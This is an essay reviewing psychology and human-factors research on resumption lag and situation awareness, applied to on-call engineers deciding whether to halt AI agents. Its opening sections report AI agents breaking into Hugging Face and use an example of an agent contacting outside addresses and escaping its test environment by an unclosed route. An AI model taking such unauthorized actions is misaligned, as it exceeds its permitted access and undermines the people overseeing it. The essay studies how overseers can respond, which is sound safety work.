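# Resumption lag and rebuilding situation awareness after interruption

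## The interval between an alert and an informed decision

Someone who returns to a task, or comes to it for the first time, needs time to understand the situation before making a sound decision. Psychologists who study interruptions have timed how quickly people resume interrupted work. Human factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, have timed how quickly pilots, drivers and control-room operators regain their understanding of a situation after losing it. The published times range from about a second to hours, in large part because researchers started and stopped timing at different moments. Readers therefore need to know which moments a study used to interpret its figures.

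The question matters to companies that run AI systems with a person on call. This person, the approver, must consent before a consequential action goes ahead or continues. For example, a monitoring system might page an engineer who is busy with something else because an AI agent she was not watching has opened network connections that its task did not call for. She has to decide whether to stop it.

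OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the company's technical report on the incident, its most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. The company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, about two weeks before the break-in, a security tool had flagged agents probing the internal network. The on-call responders investigated and advised that the run did not have to stop.

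### From the page to the action

The engineer's interval has eight stages. First, she has to notice the alert, which can take a moment or all night. OpenAI is building a way to terminate evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page. Second, she has to leave what she was doing. In *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, Wintersberger, Green and Riener break down how automated cars hand control back to people. They point out that leaving a task is partly mental and partly physical, since a driver may have to put down food or move a seat before looking at the road properly. Third, the engineer has to gain access by logging in and finding the right run among many. Drivers mostly skip this stage because the road is already in front of them.

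Once the run is on her screen, she perceives what is there, works out what it means and projects what will happen if nobody intervenes. She then chooses a response and carries it out. This last step may take longer than pressing a button, because OpenAI was still developing company-wide tools for finding and halting evaluations when it wrote its report.

Researchers have divided this interval into several named parts, and two of the names come from the psychology of interruptions. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, illustrate them with a phone that rings during a conversation with a colleague. The interruption lag runs from the first ring to the start of the call, giving a person a brief chance to make a mental note of where the conversation stood. The resumption lag runs from the end of the call until the conversation starts again.

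| Interval | Clock starts | Clock stops | Place on the engineer's timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption lag | Warning of an interruption | Start of the interrupting task | Noticing the page and leaving her own work |
| Resumption lag | End of an interruption | First action on the resumed task | Only if she was already following this run and is coming back to it |
| Takeover time | Request to take control | First action on the controls, with or without understanding | From the page to the action, whatever she skips in between |
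| Reorientation time | First look at the situation | Understanding good enough to choose between the available actions | Perceiving, understanding and projecting |
| Time budget | Request to act | The moment when action comes too late | The limit within which all eight stages must fit |

It is easy to mistake when the resumption lag occurs. If an engineer was writing code when the page arrived, the AI incident is the interruption and the code is the task she will resume, so her resumption lag comes after the decision about the agent. The lag comes before the decision only if she had been watching the agent, left to do something else and has now returned.

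Takeover time is a measure from research on automated driving. Wintersberger and colleagues distinguish a "sufficient" handover, which is complete when the driver is physically able to drive, from a "full" one, which is complete when the driver has also regained awareness of the situation. They observe that many studies time only the physical reaction, such as putting a hand on the wheel or a foot on the brake. Studies also tend to publish the minimum or mean time, but a designer who wants to give nearly everyone enough time needs to know how long the slowest drivers take.

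A driver may take back control from an automated system long before knowing whether it is safe to change lanes. The review that opens the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports that drivers on real roads took back control in about 3 seconds on average. In a separate experiment, people who watched traffic videos of different lengths needed 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the other cars were moving relative to their own. These were different people doing different tasks, so subtracting one time from the other would not give the length of the interval.

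The time available to respond depends on the situation, not on the person. Under the United Nations regulation for automated lane-keeping systems, a driver has 10 seconds to respond before the car brings itself to a safe stop. OpenAI's 30-minute limit is different because it sets when staff should give up on diagnosis and pause. The time actually available in an AI incident depends on what the agent is doing, and it could be much shorter than 30 minutes.

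### Situation awareness and its three levels

Mica Endsley's model divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving, understanding and projecting. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, found that all 14 of the systematic reviews they examined referred to this model. At level 1, the engineer sees that the agent has contacted outside addresses. At level 2, she understands that its task gave it no reason to do so, and that it got out by a route the test environment should have closed. At level 3, she expects that it will try other routes if it keeps running, and that other agents in the same evaluation may do the same.

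Situation awareness rises and falls during a single task. In *Situation Awareness Recovery*, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) used the title phrase to name the process of restoring awareness after it has degraded, and they used interruptions to degrade it deliberately. In *Getting Back Up to Speed*, St. John and Smallman (2006) list airspace monitoring, plant operation and wildfire fighting among the jobs in which interruptions degrade awareness.

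Moens and colleagues cite some critics who think the model's levels separate processes that in practice run together. In one alternative, the perceptual cycle, people's expectations guide where they look, and what they see revises those expectations. This seems right for the approver's case. An engineer who has had four false alarms this week will probably look for signs of a fifth, and what she finds will send her back to look again. The stages from perceiving to choosing are therefore better read as things that have to happen than as a strict sequence, and adding up times that different experimenters measured for each stage does not give a reliable total.

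### How researchers measure awareness

Situation awareness can't be observed directly, so every method measures it indirectly. In the method with the most evidence behind it, the experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, then asks what is there, what it means and what will happen next. The experimenter marks the answers against those of experts with full knowledge of the scene. Endsley's version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Moens and colleagues report an analysis of 152 studies in which SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness 85.5% of the time, rising to 94% in the 64 studies that used it as intended.

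The method's main weakness is that it requires pausing the situation, which is impossible in a live incident. Writing good questions also requires a detailed analysis of the task beforehand, and reviewers disagree about whether the freezes disturb what people know. A single freeze gives a score but doesn't show how long awareness takes to form. To measure that, an experimenter has to let people look for different lengths of time before stopping them.

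The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids the freeze by questioning participants while they work. The experimenter asks one question at a time and records the accuracy and response time of each answer. But participants can look up answers on their displays or delay a question until a quieter moment, so their scores partly reflect how busy they were. SPAM detected expected differences in only 64% of cases, and in 6 of the 15 studies that used it, the questions negatively affected performance or workload.

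Eye tracking records continuously without asking people questions. It captures where they look, which indicates level 1 situation awareness (perception) at best, because the engineer can look straight at the decisive line of a log and not understand it. The readings also change with workload, emotion and lighting.

Many researchers infer awareness from performance, using reaction times, steering, lane position or collisions. These data are easy to collect, but the inference assumes that awareness leads directly to good performance, which Moens and colleagues call erroneous. The Department for Transport makes the same point about the time drivers take to put their hands on the wheel, since they can do this before looking properly at the road. A person may also understand a situation well and still handle it badly.

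The easiest option would be to ask people whether they understand. Moens and colleagues found that self-ratings mostly do not correlate with the results of probe methods. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people rate their awareness more generously when they have just done well. An approver's statement that she is "up to speed" is therefore rather weak evidence that she is.

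### A working test of an informed decision

A usable test of whether a decision is informed can follow the form of the freeze probe. The person deciding should be able to say what is happening, what will probably happen next and what would be lost under each option. The answers must be specific enough for someone who knows the system to mark them right or wrong. The engineer would have to name the agent and the boundary it has crossed, and estimate what it will do in the next half hour if she lets it run. She would also need to know what stopping it would destroy, whether the run could restart afterwards, and how bad it would be to wrongly let it continue.

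To make an informed decision, the person responding to an alert doesn't need complete awareness, only enough understanding to choose between the available actions. Whether her decision is informed depends on what she knew when she made it, regardless of the outcome, because an uninformed guess can turn out well.

A holding action is a reversible step, such as a pause, that allows time for a decision. A person can reasonably take one before passing the test. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, an engineer who is still confused at the deadline pauses the activity, then decides whether to resume or end it once she is informed. The rule assumes that pausing does little harm. If a pause would do damage, the engineer needs to know that before she orders one.

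### Three starting states

How long she needs depends heavily on what she knew before the page arrived. She may be an interrupted worker who was following this run an hour ago and left it for a meeting. Couffe and Michael (2017), in *Failures Due to Interruptions or Distractions*, define an interruption partly by the person having suspended a task and intending to return to it. An interrupted worker already knows what the run is for and what normal looks like, and had some next step in mind. She has to recall all this and check what has changed.

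She may instead be a supervisor who was out of the loop, meaning that she was responsible for an automated process without following or controlling it. The "user-in-charge" in the Department for Transport's study has this role by law. This person sits at the controls of a self-driving car, need not watch the road, and must take over on request. Users-in-charge know how to drive and how traffic generally behaves, but they don't know what the traffic around them is doing when the request comes. An engineer who launched an agent on Monday and has not looked at it since is in much the same position.

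The person paged may instead be a newcomer, such as a security engineer on the night rota who has never heard of the experiment. She has no suspended work on it and no intention to return to it. On Couffe and Michael's definition, the page therefore interrupts whatever she was doing, but the AI incident is new to her and has no resumption lag.

A resumption time measured in people returning to a task cannot be applied directly to people who are new to it. Trafton and colleagues explain resumption as memory retrieval. Something on the screen or in the person's thoughts revives a stored goal, which guides the next action. The lags of a second or two that laboratories report for simple tasks measure how long that retrieval takes. A newcomer looking at the same screen may have no stored goal to revive. She has to learn what the interrupted worker only has to remember, and there is no reason to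 expect a fixed multiplier to convert one time into the other.

Figures from driving studies may also underestimate the time a newcomer to an AI evaluation needs. Every participant in those studies already knew what lanes, brakes and mirrors are for, while the newcomer may not know which of a thousand log entries are routine. Conversely, a time measured with newcomers would overestimate what the person who built the evaluation needs. However, a worker who returns with prior knowledge may act on an understanding of the situation that is out of date.

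Some approvers will fit more than one state. The engineer might know the agent well but never have seen the network it is moving through. She would then be a supervisor of the agent but a newcomer to the network, and would probably spend most of her time on the network.

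## How memory holds and recovers a suspended task

An engineer who returns to a run after an hour away at a meeting has to recall her next step. Psychologists have measured this recall more precisely than any other part of reorientation, mostly in students doing simple computer tasks with interruptions of less than a minute. Many of their experiments test one theory, which Altmann and Trafton developed in *Memory for goals* (2002) to explain how people keep track of unfinished steps in a puzzle.

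### The memory-for-goals model

In Altmann and Trafton's model, a goal is an intention that a person holds in mind, such as "look up the address the agent contacted". The model treats goals as ordinary memories, which fade and compete with each other. Older theories placed goals in a stack, with the newest on top, and assumed that when a person finished the top goal, she could recall the one beneath it perfectly. But people do forget goals. For example, they take their photocopies and leave the original in the machine, because removing it comes after they have what they came for.

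Every goal has a level of activation, which stands for how readily it comes to mind. The most active goal at any instant is the one that directs behaviour. Part of its activation depends on its history:

m = ln(n / √T)

Here m is the goal's activation, n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal, and T is the time since she formed it. Each retrieval raises n and therefore m. If she doesn't retrieve the goal, T grows while n stays the same, so the activation decays, quickly at first and then more slowly.

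Strengthening a new goal takes time because the model allows about one retrieval every 100 milliseconds. The goal's activation has to rise above the interference level, Altmann and Trafton's term for the expected activation of the strongest competing earlier goal. A second or two of concentration is usually enough. Concentrating longer can cause problems later, because a heavily strengthened goal keeps coming to mind after the person has finished with it.

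A person forms newer goals while she is away from a task, and these are more active than the old one when she comes back. The old goal then needs priming, which is a boost from a cue. The cue can be an object on the screen or a thought. Priming works only if she attended to the cue and the goal together before she left, so a window she never looked at while planning her next step won't remind her of that step.

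### A worked example

If the engineer concentrates on her next step for one second before leaving, at ten retrievals a second, n is 10. Activation is defined as zero at the moment the goal forms, when n and T both equal 1, so this calculation also counts T in steps of 100 milliseconds. Zero is also the retrieval threshold, below which a goal does not come to mind without a cue.

| Moment | n | T (steps of 100 ms) | Activation |
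|---|---|---|---|
| She leaves the task | 10 | 10 | 1.15 |
| 3 seconds away | 10 | 40 | 0.46 |
| 9 seconds away | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 58 seconds away | 10 | 590 | −0.89 |
| 58 seconds away, with 15 rehearsals | 25 | 590 | 0.03 |

The goal's activation falls to the threshold after nine seconds. If she had concentrated for two seconds, it would have taken 38 seconds, because doubling n offsets a fourfold increase in T. Rehearsing the step about once every four seconds would keep it just retrievable for all 58 seconds.

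Other goals compete with the suspended step. If she concentrated for one second on the interrupting task's last goal too, finishing three seconds before she came back, that goal's activation is 0.46. The suspended step's is −0.89, so a cue has to add more than 1.35 to make it the more active of the two. Activation also fluctuates at random, so she usually, but not always, retrieves the more active goal.

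These numbers illustrate how the parts of the model fit together and do not predict anyone's memory. Trafton and colleagues note that this simple form of the equation matches behaviour reasonably well only up to a few tens of seconds. Altmann and Trafton first tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people repeatedly put off a move until they have made others that clear the way for it. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends the model to remembering to do something later.

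### The video-recorder experiments

If goals decay, people should resume more slowly after longer interruptions, but several early studies found no such effect. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, suspected two reasons. Researchers had often measured performance on whole tasks, which can hide a delay of a second or less, and some had used interruptions so long that most of the decay had already happened. Monk and colleagues therefore used short interruptions and measured the time to the first action afterward.

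In their first experiment, 12 students programmed a simulated video recorder, clicking buttons to set a show's start time, end time, day and channel. The details of the show stayed on a card beside the monitor. After 3, 5 or 7 seconds the recorder disappeared, and the student had to follow an erratically moving aeroplane with the mouse for 3, 8 or 13 seconds. The recorder then came back, with the cursor where the student had left it. The resumption lag was the time from that moment to the first click on a button.

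The mean lag was 1,548 milliseconds. On trials without interruptions, the same students averaged 949 milliseconds between clicks, so an interruption added about 600 milliseconds. On interrupted trials, though, they clicked every 510 milliseconds once they were under way, and compared with that pace, each interruption added about a second. The lag grew by roughly 31 milliseconds for every extra second away.

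The second experiment had another 12 students and interruptions of 3 to 58 seconds. Monk and colleagues excluded one student who had ignored the aeroplane. The average lags closely followed this curve:

resumption lag in milliseconds = 1032 + 189.4 ln(seconds away)

This gives a resumption lag of 1,240 milliseconds after a 3-second interruption and 1,801 after a 58-second one. Each doubling of the interruption's length adds 131 milliseconds. (Monk and colleagues write "log", but only the natural logarithm comes close to the rise they report between 3 and 13 seconds.) Monk and colleagues estimate that the curve begins to level off somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds.

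The curve accounts for 98.9% of the variation among the averages, but there were only six averages and they rose fairly smoothly, so other curves that flatten out would probably fit about as well.

The results favour decay over two other possible causes. The first is that goals from earlier in the session piled up and interfered with the current one. More frequent interruptions should then have made lags longer, but Monk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which they made lags shorter. The second is that students kept both tasks in mind during short interruptions and gave up during long ones. The lags should then have jumped at some point, but they didn't. Monk and colleagues still accept that interference also contributes strongly to forgetting.

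### Why the curve does not extend to an hour

The formula gives a lag of about 2.6 seconds for an engineer who has been away for an hour, and 3.6 seconds if she has been away for a week. Nobody picks up a complicated investigation that quickly after a week, so the formula must leave out most of what she has to do to resume.

Monk and colleagues draw no conclusions about interruptions longer than one minute, because they have no data on them. The recorder also stayed as the student had left it, whereas an AI agent keeps working while the engineer is in her meeting. She has to recover situation awareness by finding out what the agent has done, as well as recall her goal. Monk and colleagues also timed students only until their next click. A correct click showed that the student remembered which button came next, but an informed decision requires knowing far more than that.

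Resumption times measured in one task do not apply to another, even for short interruptions. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, had 20 students rearrange coloured discs on three pegs to match a picture. The students planned each solution before carrying it out, and on some trials a mood questionnaire interrupted them after the third move. The fourth move took 2.65 seconds without an interruption, about 4.9 seconds after a 6-second interruption and about 6.1 seconds after an 18-second one.

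Tripling the length of the interruption therefore added 1.2 seconds, compared with only 0.2 seconds on the video-recorder curve. A likely reason is that the students had to recover a plan they had made themselves, not just the next button in a routine. Programmers returning to code may have much more to recover.

### What fills the interruption

What people do during an interruption can matter as much as how long it lasts. In a third experiment, Monk and colleagues divided 36 students into three groups. During interruptions of 3, 8 or 13 seconds, one group looked at a blank screen and another followed the aeroplane. The third group heard a new letter every 1.6 seconds and judged whether it came earlier or later in the alphabet than the previous one.

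Hodgetts and Jones ran a similar comparison with 27 students solving disc puzzles. Every interruption lasted nine seconds, and the target picture disappeared after the planning stage, so the students had to carry out their plans from memory.

| During the interruption | Lag, video recorder | Lag, disc puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.32 s | 2.84 s |
| Easier task | 1.61 s (aeroplane) | 5.17 s (simple sums) |
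| Harder task | 1.79 s (letters) | 6.80 s (sums with carrying) |

The same move in the disc puzzle took 1.99 seconds without an interruption. On the memory-for-goals account, harder interrupting tasks are more disruptive because they leave less opportunity for rehearsal. Consistent with this, Monk and colleagues also found that each extra second away added 39 milliseconds to the lag in the letter group and only 11 in the blank-screen group. The aeroplane group supports the account less well, because its lag rose by 13 milliseconds per second, which was not statistically reliable, although the same task had produced a rise of more than 30 in both earlier experiments.

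Lost rehearsal is probably not the whole explanation. The students Hodgetts and Jones tested could rehearse freely in front of a blank screen and were still 0.85 seconds slower than without an interruption. The number of competing goals doesn't explain the pattern either, since the simple condition contained four sums and the hard condition only one. Hodgetts and Jones suggest that a hard task uses up a limited supply of activation that would otherwise help maintain the suspended goal.

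They also checked whether the delay came simply from switching tasks. When the sums came between two puzzles instead of in the middle of one, students did not take reliably longer to start the next puzzle, even after hard sums. The delay seems to come from having to hold on to an unfinished plan. An engineer who can finish a line of inquiry before her meeting should therefore lose less time than one who has to leave halfway through.

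### Warnings before an interruption

According to the model, a few seconds' notice should help because people can use the time to strengthen a goal and link it to a cue. Trafton and colleagues tested this with 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who planned missions for simulated tanks. In each of three sessions, a radar task interrupted them ten times for about 30 seconds each. Eight participants saw a pair of eyes flash on the screen eight seconds before each interruption, after which the mouse and keyboard stopped working. The other nine had no warning.

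All participants talked aloud as they worked, so Trafton and colleagues could count how often they prepared to resume the task. The warned group prepared before or during 13.5 of the 30 interruptions on average, and the unwarned group during 3.1. Most of the preparatory remarks (62%) were about what to do on returning, such as reducing a tank's load. The rest reviewed the state of the task.

In the first session, the eight-second warning shortened the resumption lag by about four seconds, only half the time the warning took up. From the second session on, it made no reliable difference, because the unwarned group had learned to resume faster. Trafton and colleagues think a warning of one or two seconds might work equally well.

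Hodgetts and Jones, who also ran the disc-puzzle study, found further support for this in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (2006). When the screen froze for two seconds before the questionnaire covered it, the lag fell from 6.65 to 4.81 seconds, a drop about as long as the pause itself. The result counts against a competing model by Anderson and Douglass, who thought that people rarely bother to prepare. But people do not seem to prepare very strategically. In Hodgetts and Jones's earlier experiments, students who knew that an interruption would be long spent no more time preparing than those who expected a short one.

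If a page pulls an engineer away from her code, a warning like this will help her return to the code later but won't help her understand the incident.

### Cues on return

The model also requires the right cue to be present when the person returns to the task. Hodgetts and Jones tested this by swapping the colours of the discs during the interruption and changing the target picture to match, so the correct moves stayed the same. The lag rose from 4.83 to 5.69 seconds. In another experiment, changing the colour of the pegs had no effect, presumably because people didn't need peg colours to plan a move.

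Hodgetts and Jones then combined the two manipulations in an experiment with 40 more students. A three-second pause before the interruption helped only if the discs kept their colours, as would be expected if students used the pause to link their next move to what they saw. Hodgetts and Jones acknowledge that the colours may have had an effect for another reason: students who saw a changed display may have stopped to check whether their plan still worked. An engineer returning to a live system would also be right to make that check.

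The evidence on how long people need to form these links is mixed. In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton (2004) gave the tank task to 96 students, whose resumption lag averaged 3.8 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds between ordinary actions. The students had warnings of two, four, six or eight seconds, during which the task either stayed visible or disappeared. Seeing the task helped reliably only when the warning lasted eight seconds, and that difference seems to have arisen because students looking at a blank screen resumed more slowly after longer warnings, perhaps because they were bored.

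A worker who returns to an interrupted task keeps much of her plan. In Hodgetts and Jones's research, students took 19 or 20 seconds on average to plan a new puzzle but far less to resume an interrupted one, so they must have remembered at least part of their solution.

### Interruptions of a second or less

Very short breaks also slow people down when they resume a task. In *Very Brief Interruptions Result in Resumption Cost*, Monk, Boehm-Davis and Trafton (2004) blanked the video-recorder screen every five seconds while 12 students were using it. The students had nothing to do but wait. Their next click took 706 milliseconds without an interruption, 974 after a blank of either a quarter of a second or a full second, and 1,115 after five seconds.

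Monk and colleagues conclude that goals decay very quickly. But decay does not fully explain the lag, because the lag was not longer after one second than after a quarter of a second. Some of the delay is probably the fixed time it takes to find one's place again after losing sight of a display. The longer lags in the other experiments likely include this time too.

### Errors on resumption

People can resume a task quickly but incorrectly. In the 2008 video-recorder experiments, Monk and colleagues counted a click as an error if it departed from the student's usual order for setting the recorder. In the second experiment, errors rose from 2% after 3-second interruptions to 10% after those of 38 or 58 seconds. They excluded these clicks from the lag calculations, so the published times describe only successful resumptions.

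Altmann and Trafton (2015), in *Brief Lags in Interrupted Sequential Performance*, give the example of someone who forgets to record a dose of medicine, which may lead to a second dose. To study such errors, they had 150 people repeat a seven-step sequence about 45 times each. Each step was a simple choice about a letter and a digit, and nothing on the screen showed which step came next. About once every six steps, participants had to stop and type two 14-letter strings.

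In their account, a person keeps her place by recalling the step she has just done, then using her knowledge of the sequence to find the next one. She repeats work if she recalls an earlier step by mistake, and she skips the next step if she wrongly believes she has already done it. An engineer who returns to a half-finished containment procedure could make either mistake within seconds while feeling quite sure of herself.

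Altmann and Trafton also found that one-second blank pauses between some of the steps improved accuracy. They think the latest step stands out after a pause because it stays in a person's attention while memory of earlier steps fades. In their earlier work with the same task, interruptions as short as 2.7 seconds reduced accuracy. A blank second therefore seems to help people keep their place, although it slowed the next click on the video recorder.

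### Remembering a place and remembering a partial result

Two other accounts differ over what a person recovers when she resumes a task. Ratwani and Trafton argue that people rely partly on spatial memory. They recorded eye movements and found that people tended to look back near the spot where they had stopped instead of starting again from the top. Interruptions that required spatial thinking made it harder to return to that spot.

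Some of the experiments above fit this view. Several of Hodgetts and Jones's students said they had remembered their solutions as movements between pegs, without putting them into words. The video recorder also returned the cursor to its old position, which may partly explain why those lags were so short. Trafton and colleagues moved the cursor to a corner of the screen and deactivated every window to remove such help. But people must remember more than location, because changing the colours of the discs slowed them down even though every disc was in the same place.

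The other account concerns the problem state, the partial result a person needs for her next step, such as the digit she is carrying in a sum. Borst, Taatgen and van Rijn propose that the mind can hold only one problem state at a time. If the interrupting task also requires one, it replaces the first, which the person has to retrieve from memory when she returns. Interruptions should therefore do the most harm when both tasks involve partial results.

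The problem-state account fits the arithmetic experiments well. Sums with carrying slowed students who were in the middle of a puzzle but had no reliable effect on those between puzzles, who had no partial result to lose. The account explains less well why a blank screen slows people down, since waiting requires no problem state. It also doesn't explain by itself why longer interruptions lead to longer lags. Memory for goals can explain this if a displaced problem state decays like any other memory, so the two accounts are partly compatible.

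For an engineer, the partial result might be an unfinished inference, for example that the agent must have used a particular server because two other routes were closed. The screen may still show the logs she was reading when she left, but it will not show the inference unless she wrote it down.

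## Catching up when the situation has changed during the absence

When an engineer returns from a meeting to an AI agent that kept running, some of what she remembers about it is no longer true, and the next step she had planned may no longer make sense.

St. John and Smallman divide recovery into four stages. People first prepare for the interruption, if they have any warning, and afterwards recall their goal and the current step. In a changing situation, they must then detect the changes and assimilate them, which means working out what they imply and how to respond.

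Detecting changes without help is hard. A person has to recall the old scene, scan the new one and compare the two. But people tend to store only the details they need at the time, so they may have little to compare with. They also have to match the objects they remember to the ones they now see. An air-defence operator who remembers an unidentified aircraft in the north must decide, two minutes later, which of several similar symbols is that aircraft. An engineer has the same problem if the process she was watching has ended and three similar ones are now running.

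### Where people look when they return

Gartenberg and colleagues ran the two experiments in *Situation Awareness Recovery* to find out what people do at this point. In the first, participants watched short videos of an operator supervising a largely automated task. Some were then interrupted, and a questionnaire tested all participants' awareness of the situation. In the second, participants guided several vehicles to their targets themselves, and the interruption was a visual search task in a different panel of the screen.

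Gartenberg and colleagues identified four signs of recovery. After an interruption, people looked at each object more briefly, scanned more objects, were more likely to return to objects they had already looked at, and took longer to resume. These signs measure eye movements and speed, but they don't measure whether people ended up understanding the situation correctly.

Gartenberg, McCurry and Trafton (2011) found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, *Situation awareness reacquisition in a supervisory control task*, in which people steered several unmanned aircraft around hazards. After a short side task, participants quickly scanned a varied set of objects they had already seen, whereas during uninterrupted work they looked slowly at a few new ones. A quick sweep over familiar objects therefore seems typical of catching up.

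### The first action comes well before full recovery

In *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015) measured how long catching up takes. They had 62 students defend a simulated ship in four-minute scenarios. The students judged from five attributes whether each approaching aircraft was hostile, and fired missiles at the hostile ones. In half the scenarios, three yes-or-no questions replaced the display for 24 seconds while the aircraft kept moving.

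The 21 students who worked without extra support tools made their first click 2.1 seconds after the display came back, well within the range for tasks that stay unchanged. But they took longer to recover than the first click alone would suggest. Their decisions, which normally took four or five seconds each, were slower for about the first 20 seconds. Across all the students, looks at individual objects stayed shorter than usual for 40 seconds.

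Hodgetts and colleagues conclude that full awareness can take up to a minute to return. The evidence is indirect, because they timed decisions and eye movements and did not ask the students what they knew. A study can easily miss the delay, since the interruption had no detectable effect when the researchers averaged decision times over the whole four minutes.

Interruptions also made the students worse at defending the ship, as hostile aircraft got closer before the students destroyed them. No aircraft turned hostile during the interruption or in the 20 seconds before and after it, so the students missed no new threats while they were away. The experiment therefore measures only the effect of losing track of the situation. In a real absence, something important may also have happened.

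In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) studied interruptions during which the situation changed. Their 35 participants monitored about 50 aircraft and reported every significant change, such as an unidentified aircraft turning towards the ship or suddenly losing altitude. Each 15-minute scenario had three 30-second interruptions, with one or two significant changes during each, and two 120-second interruptions, with five or six during each.

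Participants with an ordinary display took 17 seconds on average to report a change that happened while they were watching. They took 23 seconds to report one that had happened while they were away, not counting the time when the screen was blank. They probably took longer partly because they returned to several changes and could report only one at a time.

### Changes that people never notice

These times include only the changes that participants reported correctly. St. John and Smallman report that, in the same experiment, people without special tools missed 30% of significant changes while they were watching and as many as 48% of those that happened during an interruption. A miss generally meant that someone had not reported the change within three minutes or before the scenario ended. The 23-second average therefore leaves out up to nearly half of the changes.

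People miss changes partly because they rely on seeing them happen. A sudden movement or flicker draws the eye, but a person who returns afterwards sees only the result. Even a very short lapse of attention can make someone miss a change. Durlach, a psychologist at the US Army Research Institute, found that people detected fewer than half of the icon changes that coincided with the end of another task.

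Changes also accumulate during an absence. In *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display*, people monitored a military map for icons that appeared or vanished. They detected a change 79.6% of the time when it happened alone and 69.3% of the time when two others happened with it. They detected all three 37% of the time. If each detection were independent, the figure would be 33%, so finding one change seems to have helped little in finding the rest.

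After a longer absence, an engineer may have several changes to notice. If she has a 52% chance of noticing each of five changes, and the chances are independent, she will notice all five about 4% of the time. The real figure would depend on how visible the changes were. In the map study, people were worse at noticing that an icon had disappeared than that one had appeared. An engineer might similarly notice a new alarm but miss a log that has stopped updating.

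### Why a missed change is usually worse than a slow return

Suppose the engineer left for her meeting after the agent had contacted one outside address, and she planned to block that address when she got back. During the meeting, the agent started using a second one. If she carries out her plan within two seconds of returning, her resumption lag is very short, but the agent can still use the second address. Reading the recent logs first would take a few minutes and lead her to block both.

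An engineer who returns with an outdated picture of the situation may feel ready to decide, so she has no reason to keep looking, whereas one who feels lost knows that she needs more time. St. John and Smallman point out that people are often overconfident about their ability to notice changes. The engineer with the outdated picture could not correctly say what is happening, which an informed decision requires, but nothing would prompt her to check.

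When time is very short, a slow return can be more dangerous than a missed change. Many missed changes are harmless, and looking into trivial ones delays the search for those that matter, but the engineer can't know in advance which kind she has missed.

### Returning to a scene that has not changed

People can recover slowly from an interruption even when the scene looks the same. In *The Chronic Detrimental Impact of Interruptions* (Loft, Sadler and colleagues, 2015), participants tracked vessels on a simulated submarine display. A 20-second interruption hid the display while they did a classification task, and the scene was essentially identical when they came back.

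Participants still had poorer situation awareness after the interruption. They were slower and less accurate at detecting changes in a vessel's heading, and slower to make correct decisions about engaging the enemy, even though these tasks came at least 40 seconds later. Loft and colleagues think participants had to work out again where the vessels were relative to each other.

This suggests that the number of things to keep track of matters, as well as whether they have changed. A person setting a video recorder needs to know only which button to press next, but someone monitoring a display needs to know the relationships among many objects. An engineer supervising a group of agents will therefore probably need more than a couple of seconds to catch up, even if the agents did nothing while she was out.

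Comparing the video recorder with the ship simulation can't separate these two causes, because the tasks differ in many other ways. The cleanest test would use one task and either let the situation continue or pause it during the absence. Labonté and Vachon (2021) propose such an experiment in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*.

### Reviving the old picture or building a new one

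Gartenberg and colleagues explain the extra scanning with the memory-for-goals model, in which familiar objects serve as cues and scanning compensates for weakened memory. Dario Salvucci developed an alternative explanation, in which people rebuild their picture of the situation from the current display because their old picture may no longer be useful.

Most of the eye movements that Gartenberg and colleagues found fit both accounts. Someone rebuilding situation awareness would also look briefly at many objects, and would return to familiar ones to check their current state, because those were important before.

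Where people look first is more informative. In an unchanged task, they tend to look first near where they stopped, as Ratwani and Trafton found in *Spatial memory guides task resumption* (2008). In the ship simulation, the students without support tools looked first at the area they had last viewed only 49% of the time, even though they spent much of their time looking at one area, the edge of the radar.

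There is no sign in Hodgetts and colleagues' counts that students remembered where they had been looking before the interruption. Their first look afterward matched their last look before it in 83 of 165 cases. If the two had been unrelated, the students' general preferences for certain areas would have produced about 88 matches. However, the areas were large and some aircraft had moved from one to another, so the students may still have remembered something about individual aircraft.

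Labonté and Vachon tested the two accounts differently, by asking which abilities help people recover. Their 110 participants watched 12 slowly moving dots and kept track of the five red ones. On most trials, arithmetic problems then covered the dots for 5, 15 or 30 seconds while the dots kept moving. When the dots reappeared, all 12 were black and motionless, and participants had to click on the five that had been red.

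The dots moved slowly enough that memory remained useful. A dot travelled 0.5 to 1.25 times its own width in five seconds, and 3 to 7.5 times its width in 30 seconds. But after 30 seconds, participants identified an average of 2.53 of the five targets, compared with the 2.08 expected from guessing.

Separate tests measured each person's working memory, meaning the ability to hold on to information despite distraction, and the speed of their visual search. The two abilities were unrelated to each other, and they predicted different parts of recovery:

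| | Predicted accuracy | Predicted speed of the first click |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Yes, after every length of interruption | Not after any interruption |
| Visual search | No | Yes, after 15 and 30 seconds |

Labonté and Vachon expected working memory to matter less after longer interruptions, but its relationship with accuracy stayed about the same. The results count against the view that people only revive old memories, since those with better working memory should then have resumed faster. They also count against the view that people only rebuild their understanding of the situation from the display, since working memory should then not have affected accuracy after 30 seconds.

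The effects were small. Someone whose working memory was one standard deviation above average identified about 0.12 more dots. Someone whose visual search was one standard deviation faster than average made the first click about 0.3 seconds sooner after a 30-second interruption. These are correlations, so other differences between people could explain part of them.

The task also favoured memory, because nothing on the screen showed which dots had been red. An engineer can look up forgotten facts in logs, so she would probably rely on the display more than these participants could, but she would still need memory to know which facts to look for. The claim that scanning merely compensates for decay therefore seems too narrow. People appear to start from what they remember and rebuild the rest.

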